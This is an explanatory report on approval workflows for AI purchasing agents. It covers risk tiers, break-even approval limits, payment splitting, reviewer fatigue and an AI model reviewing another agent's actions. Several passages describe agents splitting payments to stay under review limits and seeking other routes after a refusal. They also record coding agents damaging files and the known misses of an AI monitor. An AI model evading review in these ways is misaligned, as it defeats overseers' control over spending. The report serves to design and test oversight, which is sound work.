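IMDA's framework for Singapore lists four kinds of action that may need a person's approval: high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, atypical behavior, and actions for which users have chosen to require approval. Its example of atypical behavior is a delivery route twice as long as the median.

*AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, sorts agent actions into three tiers. Agents take low-risk, reversible actions on their own. They also go ahead with medium-risk actions, but an operator is notified. High-risk or irreversible actions need explicit approval. This is a worst-dimension rule, because either high risk or irreversibility is enough to require approval.

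Surapani and colleagues let low-risk reads proceed with narrow permissions and logging. The server that holds the resource must check medium-risk operations. External messages, permission changes, payments, deletions and software deployments need fresh approval from the owner.

| Action | IMDA | AWS | Surapani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 refundable card payment to a known supplier | Approval, if the company treats all payments as irreversible | Autonomous | Approval |
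| $40 irreversible transfer to an unknown payee | Approval | Approval | Approval |
| Change of account ownership | Approval | Approval | Approval |

The schemes agree on the dangerous cases but differ on the routine ones, which affect the workload far more. If the purchasing company followed Surapani and colleagues literally, a person would approve all 10,000 payments, which would cost far more than it saved. Their tiers are better suited to distinguishing payments from other actions than to distinguishing among payments. IMDA also gives "making payments" as an example of an irreversible action, though elsewhere it describes agents that need approval only above a set amount.

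The AWS scheme is the easiest to apply to purchasing, but it does not define low, medium or high risk, so a company still has to supply something like the table of six dimensions. AWS usefully advises enforcing the tiers through rules that software applies before an action executes. A notification works as a control only if someone reads it while they can still stop or reverse the payment.

In one of IMDA's case studies, the automation firm Dayos scored each type of internal IT request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it. About 60% of requests went into a tier that the agent handles alone, with audits every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Excluding an action is also a good option for a company whose agent makes purchases, if the agent never needs that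 action to buy anything.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a three-tier scheme much like Amazon's and adds that software could learn the boundaries between tiers from what a user habitually approves. Learning from approvals is reasonable for web searches but riskier for payments, which users may approve without looking.

### Transactions that end up in the wrong tier

A company that sorts only by amount will miss risky actions that involve no money. Changing the owner of an account costs nothing, but gives the new owner control of everything in it. Hsu and colleagues rank changes to permissions above moving funds, and call them "risk-amplifying" because they widen what an agent can do next. Opinions differ on specific actions. *Beyond the Black Box* puts password changes in its highest tier, while Dayos lets its agent handle password resets alone. They could both be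 right, since resetting an employee's forgotten password is less dangerous than changing the password to the company's bank account.

This kind of error appears in the change logs of the bank, the accounting system and the supplier directory, as edits by the agent that match no entry in the tier list. Spending reports will not show it, so if nobody reads those logs, the first sign may be an existing supplier asking why it has not been paid.

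Small purchases can also start long commitments. Suppose the agent pays $49 for the first month of a software subscription, and the contract runs for three years at $400 a month after that. The total commitment is $14,049, so the amount should rate 3 instead of 1. The technology consultancy Thoughtworks lists other commitments that may not show in the price, including exclusivity, access to data and the cost of switching supplier. The usual sign of a hidden commitment is a recurring charge without a new order. To prevent this, the company needs to require the agent to record the contract's length and renewal terms before paying, and to count a missing entry as a 3.

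Some problems appear only across several transactions. Thoughtworks points out that ten permitted purchases can together make a company dependent on one supplier. Each might be a sensible $300 order for data storage, and a reviewer who saw them separately would approve them all. Similarly, Surapani and colleagues found that none of the mechanisms they reviewed limits what an agent can learn by combining sources it may read individually. Better ratings will not solve this, because each transaction is rated separately. A monthly table of each supplier's share of spending by category would show the dependence growing, and a trigger on that share could alert a buyer.

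Tiers also go out of date when an agent gains a tool. An agent that can pay only listed suppliers is fairly safe while an employee maintains the list. If the company also lets the agent edit the list, the agent can pay anyone, although neither permission looks alarming alone. New tools are easy to find. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) counts 177,436 public tools, some of which carry out financial transactions.

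Hsu and colleagues would cancel an agent's reliability assessment when it gains a more consequential class of action, and Liu and colleagues call for reassessment after any change in capabilities, tools or setting. Certavixx Technologies argues against relying on scheduled reviews, since an annual review is too slow for a change that takes effect overnight and wasteful for a system that has not changed. An action in the agent's log that is not on the tier list is a sign that reassessment is due. A company can make such gaps safe by sending every unlisted action to the top tier. This does not catch new combinations of listed actions, so whoever grants a permission has to check it against the ones the agent already has.

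### Testing the tiers on past transactions

Tier definitions that seem clear to their author may be unclear to others. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective, and in one of their own examples they give a typical transaction agent a 1 for authority to act, a score their scale reserves for agents that only read or advise. Full authority to execute transactions should get a 3, and that one change would move the agent from medium to high risk. A weakness of the worst-dimension rule is that a single mistaken rating can change an agent's tier.

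A company can find vague tier definitions by having two people sort the same past transactions separately. They should see only what was known before each payment, because knowing that an invoice turned out to be false would influence the rating. A random sample of 200 would contain only about ten top-tier payments, so the sample should include additional unusual payments and some actions that have no price. At three minutes per transaction, the test takes the two people 20 hours in total.

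Suppose the two people produce these results:

| | Second person: low | Second person: middle | Second person: top |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person: low | 140 | 8 | 2 |
| First person: middle | 8 | 16 | 6 |
| First person: top | 2 | 6 | 12 |

They agree on 168 of the 200 transactions, or 84%. But both put three-quarters of the sample in the low tier, so they would often agree by chance. Each used the low tier for 75% of transactions, the middle for 15% and the top for 10%, which gives an expected chance agreement of 0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 59.5%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, is the share of the remaining possible agreement that they achieved:

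(0.84 − 0.595) ÷ (1 − 0.595) ≈ 0.60

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no more agreement than chance. Of the 28 transactions that at least one person put in the top tier, the raters agreed on only 12. More than half of the apparently dangerous transactions would therefore be treated differently depending on who wrote the rules into the software.

The two should then compare their ratings on each dimension. If most disagreements concern "other consequences", the company should define "long contract" or "sensitive data" more clearly and repeat the test on new transactions. Surapani and colleagues used a similar process for their review. Two of them independently rated how well ten kinds of security mechanism met seven requirements, disagreed on 9 of the 70 ratings, and settled those by discussion.

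Two people can also agree on a tier and both be wrong. The sample should therefore include several past transactions that caused trouble, such as a subscription nobody could cancel, without marking them as such. If both people put one of these in the low tier, the definitions are clear but the tiers need to change.

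## Setting the amount above which approval is needed

The tier table gave no calculation for its cut-offs of $1,000 and $10,000, and published templates often give none either. FSI-AgentGov's *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL) Trigger Definitions* (2026), a template for financial firms that build agents with Microsoft's tools, requires review of every transaction above $25,000. It uses $1,000, $5,000 and $10,000 for particular settings, and gives no calculation for any of these figures. A company can calculate its own approval limit from the cost of a review, the error rate, the share of a wrong payment that it loses, and the share of errors that reviewers catch.

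### The break-even amount

A review pays for itself when the loss it prevents, on average, exceeds its cost:

error rate × share lost × catch rate × amount > cost of a review

The approval limit is the amount at which the two sides are equal:

approval limit = cost of a review ÷ (error rate × share lost × catch rate)

For the purchasing company, this amount is $10 ÷ (0.01 × 0.5 × 0.8) = $2,500. Reviewing a payment prevents an average loss of 0.4% of its amount, which for a $2,500 payment equals the $10 cost of the review.

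The calculation adapts a standard rule for deciding whether a precaution is worth taking. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a paper on combining probability estimates, cites a 1977 version by Murphy, in which a review is worthwhile if the probability of a fault exceeds the cost of the review divided by the loss. That version assumes that reviewers catch every fault, but *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) allows for errors that remain after review. Review is then worthwhile only if the original error rate exceeds the error rate after review plus the cost divided by the loss. The purchasing company loses $1,250 on a wrong $2,500 payment, so this sum is 0.2% + 0.8% = 1%. That equals its original error rate, which confirms that $2,500 is the break-even amount.

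*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a similar model to show why a limit can be a sharp line. If one error does not lead to others, it is cheapest to review either all of a group of similar actions or none of them. But errors can spread, for example when an agent accepts a false supplier and keeps paying it. In the paper's illustration of this case, a person should review about a fifth of actions, even though the harm from each is only a third of the cost of a review. The model is conceptual, and that fraction is not based on data. A simpler correction is to compare the limit with the whole commitment, such as all three years of the software subscription, instead of only the first payment.

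### How the limit changes with the payment

| Situation | Calculation | Approval limit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard assumptions | 10 ÷ (0.01 × 0.5 × 0.8) | $2,500 |
| New payees, with a 5% error rate | 10 ÷ (0.05 × 0.5 × 0.8) | $500 |
| Irreversible payments, with everything lost | 10 ÷ (0.01 × 1 × 0.8) | $1,250 |
| Irreversible payments to new payees | 10 ÷ (0.05 × 1 × 0.8) | $250 |
| Tired reviewers who catch 40% of errors | 10 ÷ (0.01 × 0.5 × 0.4) | $5,000 |

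A company therefore needs several limits, because a single figure would be too high for some payments and too low for others. The limit in the last row is higher because a reviewer who misses most errors prevents less loss for the same $10, so only larger payments justify the cost of a review. A company in that position would usually do better to improve its reviewing than to accept the higher limit.

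The formula can also give the error rate that a particular limit assumes. Under the company's other assumptions, a $25,000 limit suits an agent that gets 0.1% of payments wrong, and a $1,000 limit suits one that gets 2.5% wrong. A firm that copies either limit from a template is assuming an error rate it may never have measured.

Some designers prefer to let the agent decide whether to ask for approval of each payment, based on how confident it is. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives the confidence an agent should need before acting alone as 1 minus the cost of a person's labour divided by the cost of an error. If a review takes $10 of labour and an error would lose the company half of a $10,000 payment, the agent should need 1 − 10 ÷ 5,000 = 99.8% confidence. The paper also proves that any systematic bias in the agent's confidence raises the expected cost. An agent that reports 99.9% confidence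 but is right 99% of the time would send this payment when it should ask. Few companies have enough past payments of that size to detect such a small bias, so measured error rates for each type of payment are a safer basis for the limit.

### A month under different limits

Adding the cost of reviews to the losses that remain shows what each limit would cost the company in a month.

| Payments reviewed | Reviews | Review cost | Remaining loss | Total |
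|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $0 | $11,275 | $11,275 |
| Above $10,000 | 20 | $200 | $9,275 | $9,475 |
| Above $1,000 | 300 | $3,000 | $5,915 | $8,915 |
| Above $100 | 2,000 | $20,000 | $3,535 | $23,535 |
| All | 10,000 | $100,000 | $2,255 | $102,255 |

A $2,500 limit would cost even less than the $1,000 limit, which is the cheapest of these. Suppose that 150 of the 280 payments between $1,000 and $10,000 are below $2,500 and average $1,600. Reviewing them costs $1,500 and prevents only $960 of losses, so exempting them from review lowers the monthly total to $8,375.

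Setting the limit too low is much more expensive than setting it too high. A $10,000 limit costs $1,100 a month more than the best limit, $2,500, while a $100 limit costs $15,160 more. Even the best limit leaves $6,875 of losses, 61% of what the company would lose with no review, so approval can't be the only control.

These totals assume that reviewers catch 80% of errors however many payments they see. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as cases accumulate, so the best threshold depends on the workload it creates. If going from 20 reviews to 300 reduced the catch rate from 80% to 75%, the total for the $1,000 limit would be $9,250 instead of $8,915. Part of that increase comes from reviewers missing more errors in the largest payments because they also have to review smaller ones.

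### Costs that the formula leaves out

Delay is the most obvious cost missing from this calculation. Suppose that waiting for approval makes the company miss a 2% early-payment discount on one reviewed invoice in twenty. This costs 0.1% of the amount reviewed, which cuts the net saving from 0.4% to 0.3% and raises the limit to about $3,333. If the company missed the discount on one invoice in five, delay would cost 0.4%, and review would lose money at any amount. Speeding up reviews would then help more than changing the limit.

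Reviewers also refuse some good payments. If they refuse 1% of them, and each refusal costs the company 10% of the amount in rework or a lost deal, the benefit of review falls by roughly another 0.1% of the payment amount. Together with the smaller delay cost, this raises the limit to about $5,000.

Employees may also abandon a purchase to avoid the approval process, and no payment record will show it. Carril (2022), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, measured this effect in US federal contracts, where officials can use a simpler procedure below a fixed amount. The government raised that amount from $100,000 to $150,000 in fiscal year 2011. Carril estimates that this led to more than 4,000 extra contracts a year, worth $546 million, and that the stricter procedure costs the government and the contractor an average of $12,800 per contract. In his model, strict rules stop wasteful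 officials from overpaying but burden everyone else, and officials who share the government's aims handle over 82% of transactions. The best limit for the government in this model is $345,000. The actual limit rose to $350,000 in October 2025, according to George Mason University's *FAROut September 15, 2025* (2025), although prices had also risen since the years Carril used.

An approval step for an agent is far simpler than a federal tender, but it also takes time from people other than the reviewer. If two colleagues each spend $10 worth of time explaining a purchase, the review costs $30 in total and the limit should be $7,500.

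A company should also set a fixed ceiling, based on the largest loss it could comfortably bear, and review every payment above it. The formula treats a 1% chance of losing $300,000 as equal to a certain loss of $3,000, but a company with reserves of $300,000 could easily absorb a $3,000 loss and might not survive losing $300,000. Suppose its agent has paid the same landlord correctly for years, and the company estimates the error rate on rent at 0.01%. If half of each wrong payment is lost, the formula gives a limit of $250,000, so an advance rent payment of $200,000 would go out without review. Adding a ceiling costs little because few payments are large enough to exceed it.

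### Splitting one purchase into many payments

An approval limit applies to each payment, but one purchase can involve many payments. Suppose the limit is $1,000 and the agent buys $25,000 of office furniture in 26 payments of about $962. A reviewer would have checked a single $25,000 payment, preventing $100 of expected loss for $10. No one reviews the 26 smaller payments, and reviewing any one of them seems not to be worth $10, because it would prevent less than $4 of expected loss. But if the company does not need the furniture, all 26 payments are mistakes, and one review could have stopped the whole order.

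*Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) calls this pattern a "cumulative sum violation", because each payment follows the rules but the total does not. The agent may not be trying to avoid review. It might pay for each desk as it ships, or buy each item from the cheapest seller. If a bank declines a large payment, the agent might try several smaller ones to complete the task.

### What procurement records show

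Government contracts offer good evidence of how people respond to approval limits. Without a limit, the number of contracts usually falls smoothly as their value rises. If officials adjust values to avoid stricter rules, a spike appears just below the limit and a gap just above it. Economists call this "bunching" and measure it by comparing the actual numbers with the smooth curve expected without a limit.

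*Discretion at the Margin* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) applied this method to Colombia, using a database of 8.6 million purchasing processes. The limit for small purchases there depends on the size of the buyer's budget and changes each January with the minimum wage. Because round numbers stay the same from year to year, this helps to separate the effect of the limit from people's preference for them. The study found 49,631 more purchases just below the limit than the smooth curve predicted, and this excess made up 86% of all purchases in the last 5% below the limit. The spike moved with the limit each year. In Chile, the bunching below one limit disappeared after the government abolished that limit.

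The same pattern appears elsewhere. In Carril's US data, the spike moved from $100,000 to $150,000 after the rules changed. Tas (2019) found that 10–13% of the public authorities it examined in EU data had a high probability of bunching.

Most of this bunching probably does not come from splitting. Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, distinguish splitting from trimming, where an official lowers the estimated value of one purchase, for example from $7,250 to $6,900. They conclude that trimming is the main method at Colombia's lower limit, while splitting seems more important at the upper one. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño looked for purchases of similar products by the same buyer within 45 days. Purchases just below the lower limit were no more likely to have a match than purchases far from it, though they were slightly more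 likely to have a match from the same supplier. Carril found nearly the same spike among pairs of offices and firms that had only one contract together in a year, so splitting purchases between them could not explain it.

Some employees do split purchases, however. FEDweek describes an audit at the US Department of Veterans Affairs that found an employee had bought 16 hospital bed cables for about $2,900, then 16 more from the same vendor 22 minutes later. The Municipality of Anchorage's *2024 Municipal Procurement Card Review* (2026) also found several cases where employees had split transactions to get around a card's limit.

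Whether avoiding the rules does harm depends on who does it and why. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, studied a 2006 Czech reform that let officials choose which firms could bid for contracts worth less than new limits. Among manipulated contracts, the probability that a firm with hidden owners won tripled. Tas found that prices below the limit were 18–28% higher at authorities that probably kept contract values just below it. In Colombia, contracts just below the limit for open tenders attracted about half as many bidders as those just above it.

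*Procurement with Manipulation* (Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues, 2022) examined Italian public works from 2000 to 2005, when officials gained more freedom to choose bidders for contracts below €200,000 and €300,000. Contracts from bodies run by appointed officials clustered just below these limits, but here the manipulation reduced delays and cost overruns. Officials seem to have used their freedom to rehire reliable firms. So a cluster of payments just below a limit is a reason to investigate, and the investigation will sometimes show that the approval process is the problem.

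Personal favours explain some of the bunching by officials and do not carry over directly to agents, but the incentive to avoid a slow procedure could affect any agent whose instructions reward finishing quickly. Ivars and Olave Cruz argue that officials hesitate to split contracts because each one needs its own paperwork. An agent can make 26 payments with little more effort than one, so procurement data may understate how often agents will split payments.

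A company that looks only for payments just below its limit will catch an agent that sizes its payments to fit under the limit, but will miss one that buys several desks and pays for each separately, because those amounts depend on the price of a desk. Lowering an estimate to get under the limit should matter less if the company checks the amount actually paid instead. In Colombia, 46% of the contracts bunched below the open-tender limit ended up above it after later additions.

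### Rolling totals for each payee and purpose

A company can deal with most splitting by applying the approval limit to a rolling total as well as to each payment. Before a payment goes out, software adds it to everything the agent has paid the same payee in, say, the past 30 days. If the sum exceeds the limit, a person has to approve the payment. With a limit of $2,500, the third furniture payment would bring the total to about $2,885, so the software would hold that payment after only $1,923 had gone out. The furniture order might not trigger a cap on the agent's total spending, because it is small next to the $2,255,000 of other payments.

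If the agent buys the furniture from 26 different sellers, the totals for each payee will not show the combined amount, so the company also needs a total for each purpose, such as furnishing a new office. As with the risk ratings, the purpose should come from a record the agent cannot edit, in this case the employee's original request. If the agent wrote its own descriptions, it could split the total again, even by accident, by listing desks and chairs under separate purposes.

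The reviewer should approve the whole purchase, here up to $25,000, and the software should count later payments against that amount. Otherwise each of the 23 remaining payments would need another review. Regular suppliers need similar treatment. A courier that charges $100 for each of 40 deliveries a month would pass $2,500 on the 26th delivery even if nothing was wrong. One review at that point makes sense if a single mistake, such as the wrong tariff, could affect every delivery. If the errors are unrelated, the reviewer would have to check 26 invoices, which takes far longer than the 12 minutes in the formula. Agreeing a monthly amount for the courier avoids most of this work.

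A 30-day window would catch the cables bought 22 minutes apart but not payments spaced more than a month apart, so long projects need a longer window. Companies can also search old records for split purchases. Ivars and Olave Cruz matched contracts of the same type from the same buyer if they came within seven days of each other, had similar durations and differed in value by no more than 30%. They call this method naive because a careful official could vary the dates or amounts. Searches can produce too many matches to check. FEDweek reports that a review of 2018 card data from the Department of Veterans Affairs flagged 701,000 potential split purchases worth almost $800 million, without examining them in detail. If each check cost $10, reviewing them all would cost about $7 million.

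Not all payment software keeps a running total of spending. *SoK* (2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, found that authorisation rules check individual transactions but not cumulative spending. The delegation protocol in *AIP* (2026) sets a ceiling for each permission that one agent gives another, but leaves total spending to other software. AP2, a protocol for agent payments, supports cumulative budgets and limits on repeat payments, according to *ActWithin* (2026).

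The total also has to cover every agent working on the same purchase. If each agent had its own total, five agents could each spend $2,400 on the furniture without review. *Concordat* (2026), a framework for building agents, subtracts a helper agent's allowance from the delegating agent's, so they cannot both spend the same money. Software should add a payment to the total when an agent requests it. If the software adds payments only at settlement, two agents could both pass the check before either payment counts.

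The main weakness of a total for each payee is that one person can own several payees. Palguta, in *Concealed Ownership of Contractors, Manipulation of Tenders*, examined more than 15,300 Czech tenders and found that after the 2006 reform, manipulation of tender values rose much more among tenders won by firms with anonymous owners. *Recurrent losers* (2026) examined firms in the Philippines that repeatedly lost to the same winner, a possible sign of collusion. When such a pair bid for a contract, the contract's budget was just below an approval threshold in 22% of cases, compared with 10% in markets without these patterns.

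Software can combine payees that share a bank account, address, tax number or director, but it will not connect companies whose owners have hidden the link. The lower limit for new payees gives some protection. At $500, a person would review every $962 payment to a new company, so a fraudster would need at least 50 new companies, each paid once, to collect $25,000 without review. A limit on the agent's total payments to all new payees would make even that difficult, because it applies regardless of who owns them.

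## Approval before payment, by a person or by a second AI

The approval limit and the rolling totals determine which payments wait for a reviewer. Both are based on the assumption that the reviewer spends 12 minutes on each payment and catches 80% of the bad ones. In the purchasing example, the 300 payments above $1,000 carry an expected loss of $6,700 a month and cost $3,000 to review, so the reviews pay for themselves only if reviewers catch at least 45% of errors. In two experiments from 2026, people supervising AI agents caught about 60% in one and 14% in the other. The design of the approval step can therefore matter more than the exact limit.

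### What the reviewer sees

Suppose the agent is about to pay a furniture supplier $4,800. The supplier's bank details may have changed yesterday, or the company may already have paid the invoice, and neither fact appears in the payment itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that the information needed to judge an agent's action may not be in the action.

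*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of coding agents damaging users' files and found that weak user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 31 cases the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. In 80 cases the user had turned the prompts off, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session.

A useful screen for the purchasing company would contain the following:

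| On the screen | Source | Errors it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's original request | Request system | Goods nobody asked for |
| Payee, account number and date of the last change to either | Supplier directory | Fraudulent bank details |
| Order, invoice and delivery record, side by side | Accounting system | Wrong amounts, missing goods |
| Recent payments to the same payee | Bank records | Duplicates, split purchases |
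| Total commitment and last date to cancel | Contract record | Long subscriptions |
| The rule that held the payment | Approval software | Whatever the rule was meant to find |

As with the risk ratings, software should fill in this screen from records that the agent cannot edit.

IMDA recommends short approval requests that make the risk clear, instead of long logs. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, found that more transparency does not always make oversight easier. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* offers a reasonable compromise. The approval page shows only the main facts, and from there the reviewer can open the full context that the company has stored, including the agent's reasoning and data sources.

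### Options, time limits and second reviewers

A reviewer needs four options: approve, refuse, edit and ask. Editing lets the reviewer correct an order for 120 headsets to 12 without starting again. Asking lets the reviewer question the employee who wanted the goods while the payment stays on hold. Without that option, an unsure reviewer has to approve or block the purchase without knowing whether it is fine. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that major agent platforms have also moved beyond a simple yes or no. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, for example, can return a proposed action to a person who changes its details before it runs.

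For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests that reviewers write a justification before they approve or reject. On a $25,000 payment, a sentence such as "called the supplier on the old number to confirm the new account" takes a minute to write and is hard to produce without doing the check. The company should require a justification for both decisions, because approving would take less effort than rejecting if only rejections needed one.

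An approval should cover one exact payee, account and amount, and lapse if any of them changes. Otherwise the payment that goes out may differ from the one the reviewer saw. A refusal may need to cover the purpose of a payment as well as the payment itself. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another route after a user denies permission, as their developers designed them to do. An agent that cannot pay one seller for a desk may order the same desk from another, so if the company does not need a desk, the refusal should cover buying one from any seller.

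Every request also needs a time limit. AWS advises passing an unanswered request to a second reviewer or a manager and, if nobody responds, taking a safe action, usually blocking the operation. IMDA also recommends denying requests by default when reviewers are unreachable. The purchasing company might allow four working hours before a request moves to a deputy, and refuse the payment after two days. An unanswered request should never count as approved, because an attacker could then get invoices paid by sending them during a holiday.

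For the largest payments, the company can require dual authorisation. If two reviewers each catch 80% of errors independently, together they catch 96%. The second review costs another $10 and prevents an average loss of 0.08% of the amount, so it pays for itself on payments above $12,500. But a second reviewer who sees a colleague's approval may be less careful. If that reviewer catches only 40% of what the first one missed, the break-even amount doubles to $25,000. Each reviewer should therefore decide before seeing the other's answer. Evidence from visual search is mixed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which having two people search reduced misses of rare targets and another in which it did not.

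The reviewer should also be independent of whoever benefits from the payment. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call this role separation and warn that a reviewer who gains from approving has an incentive not to intervene. An office manager who has waited three weeks for headsets has that incentive, but also knows better than anyone in accounts whether they are the right ones. So the company can ask the manager to confirm the choice and someone in accounts to approve the payment.

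### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave a figure of 93%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users click through without reading, noting that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests.

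The approval rate alone cannot prove this. In the purchasing example, where 1% of payments are wrong, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them and a reviewer who never looked would approve 100%. A reviewer who approved only 97% would be refusing at least two good payments for every bad one. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The comparison with plans is suggestive, but users can reject a plan because it is incomplete or they have changed their minds, and they seldom have a similar reason to stop an agent from running a test.

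Other evidence does point to carelessness. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, participants described clicking through familiar prompts, becoming less careful over time and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Anthropic also found that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. But measuring how careful reviewers are requires knowing which requests were bad.

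### Experiments with known errors

Anthropic paid for such a test. A research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

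People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those that went too far. Even so, 11 of them approved a $25 airport lounge pass that the task did not call for, and 12 approved $12 of travel insurance. Some may have approved these purchases because they liked the idea, not by oversight.

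A second group in Yan's study saw only the ten actions that an AI model had escalated, including all seven unrequested ones, and blocked 53.9%. Fewer prompts did not seem to make people more careful, although sessions of about 11 minutes were probably too short to cause much fatigue. A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They mostly chose "ask me", then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came back to them. All three groups reported feeling similarly high control, so a company should not rely on its reviewers' impression that they are in control.

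One likely reason for the gap between 60% and 14% is that unrequested actions were common in Yan's study, while Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command in a whole session. When people search for something by eye, as airport staff do when they check X-ray images for weapons, they miss a larger share of targets as targets become rarer. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe miss rates that rise from 10% to 30–40% or more when targets become rarer and nothing else changes.

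Their meta-analysis, which combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications, found that people start to demand more evidence before they report a target, but do not become reliably worse at telling targets from other items. It found no reliable difference in this respect between novices and professionals such as radiologists. It also found signs of publication bias, so the true effect may be smaller. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) put more weight on attention in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, based on an experiment with 60 people. Shorter sessions should help a reviewer whose attention wanders, while one who has come to expect no errors may need to see more of them.

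Automation bias adds to the problem, because the person approving the payment is checking a system that is usually right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. That is another reason to make refusing a payment as easy as approving it.

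Automation bias may be less of a problem for companies with trained staff. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies and not in four others. In all four, experts did tasks from their own field. Many of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the answer and good reason to finish quickly, which may also be true of Anthropic's testers.

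### From coding to payments

Payment reviewers have several advantages over people who approve a coding agent's commands. Checking invoices is part of an accounts clerk's job, whereas a programmer sees each prompt as an interruption. The clerk can compare the invoice with an order and a delivery note, but even an expert may find it hard to predict what a command will do. Payment reviewers also have fewer requests to check, since 300 reviews a month is about 14 per working day for the whole company, while Anthropic says its users may face dozens or hundreds of prompts a day.

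Errors are rare here too. Only three of those 300 payments are likely to be wrong, so a reviewer may go weeks without seeing a bad one. Reviewers are probably under time pressure as well, especially at the end of the month. A catch rate as low as 13.6% would prevent about $911 of losses for $3,000 of reviewing. That rate is too pessimistic for trained staff with good records, but assuming 80% without measuring it would be unjustified.

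Approving purchases in a consumer wallet looks more like approving a coding agent's actions. The same person asks for the purchase, wants it to go through and approves it on a phone, often without a second document to check it against. The evidence from coding agents is therefore more worrying for a shopper who confirms 20 small purchases a week than for an accounts department.

### How a second AI reviews actions

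Anthropic's auto mode, an alternative to permission prompts, uses a second AI model as the reviewer. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without review, and so do edits inside the user's project. The reviewer checks nearly everything else, including shell commands and requests to outside services.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files it has read. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It removes the outside material because an attacker may have hidden instructions in it.

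Review has two stages. In the first, the model gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. Only flagged actions go to the second stage, where the model reasons before it answers. It compares the action with more than 20 rules about what to block, then with a list of exceptions, and finally with what the user asked for. If it blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer method. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system stops and asks a person.

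When Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second cut this to 0.4%. The full system missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A reviewer checking a purchasing agent would make the same mistake if it treated "sort out the Acme invoices" as permission to pay one that the company disputes.

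A payment reviewer could work similarly. It would receive the employee's request, the mandate, the proposed payment and the supplier's record, but not the agent's argument for paying. It would approve payments that match, refuse those that break a rule, and refer the payment to a person when a record is missing or the request is ambiguous. Some cases, such as payments to changed bank details, should go to a person regardless of the AI's result.

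Suppose the rates from coding applied to all 10,000 of the company's payments. The AI would flag 83 of the 100 bad payments and about 40 good ones. People would then review 123 payments, which would take about 25 hours and cost $1,230. At a catch rate of 80%, they would prevent about $7,490 of losses, compared with $5,360 from reviewing every payment above $1,000. Two-thirds of the payments they saw would be wrong, so they would be less likely to miss errors through lack of practice. But nobody has shown that these rates apply to invoices, and the calculation leaves out the cost of running the AI.

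### Anthropic's comparison of automatic and manual review

Anthropic gave its AI reviewer the same dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers had seen. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. From the totals that Anthropic published, the results divide as follows:

| | AI blocked | AI allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

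The AI did far better than the testers, and its block rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. Adding the testers as a second check would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because they refused just 6 of the 116 commands that the AI allowed. Testers refused 5% of the commands that the AI allowed and 15% of those it blocked, so the ones it allowed were apparently harder for people to catch as well.

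This is good evidence that an AI reviewer does better than a bored human, but weaker evidence that it does better than a careful one, since the testers had no projects of their own at risk. According to the earlier article, the change is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

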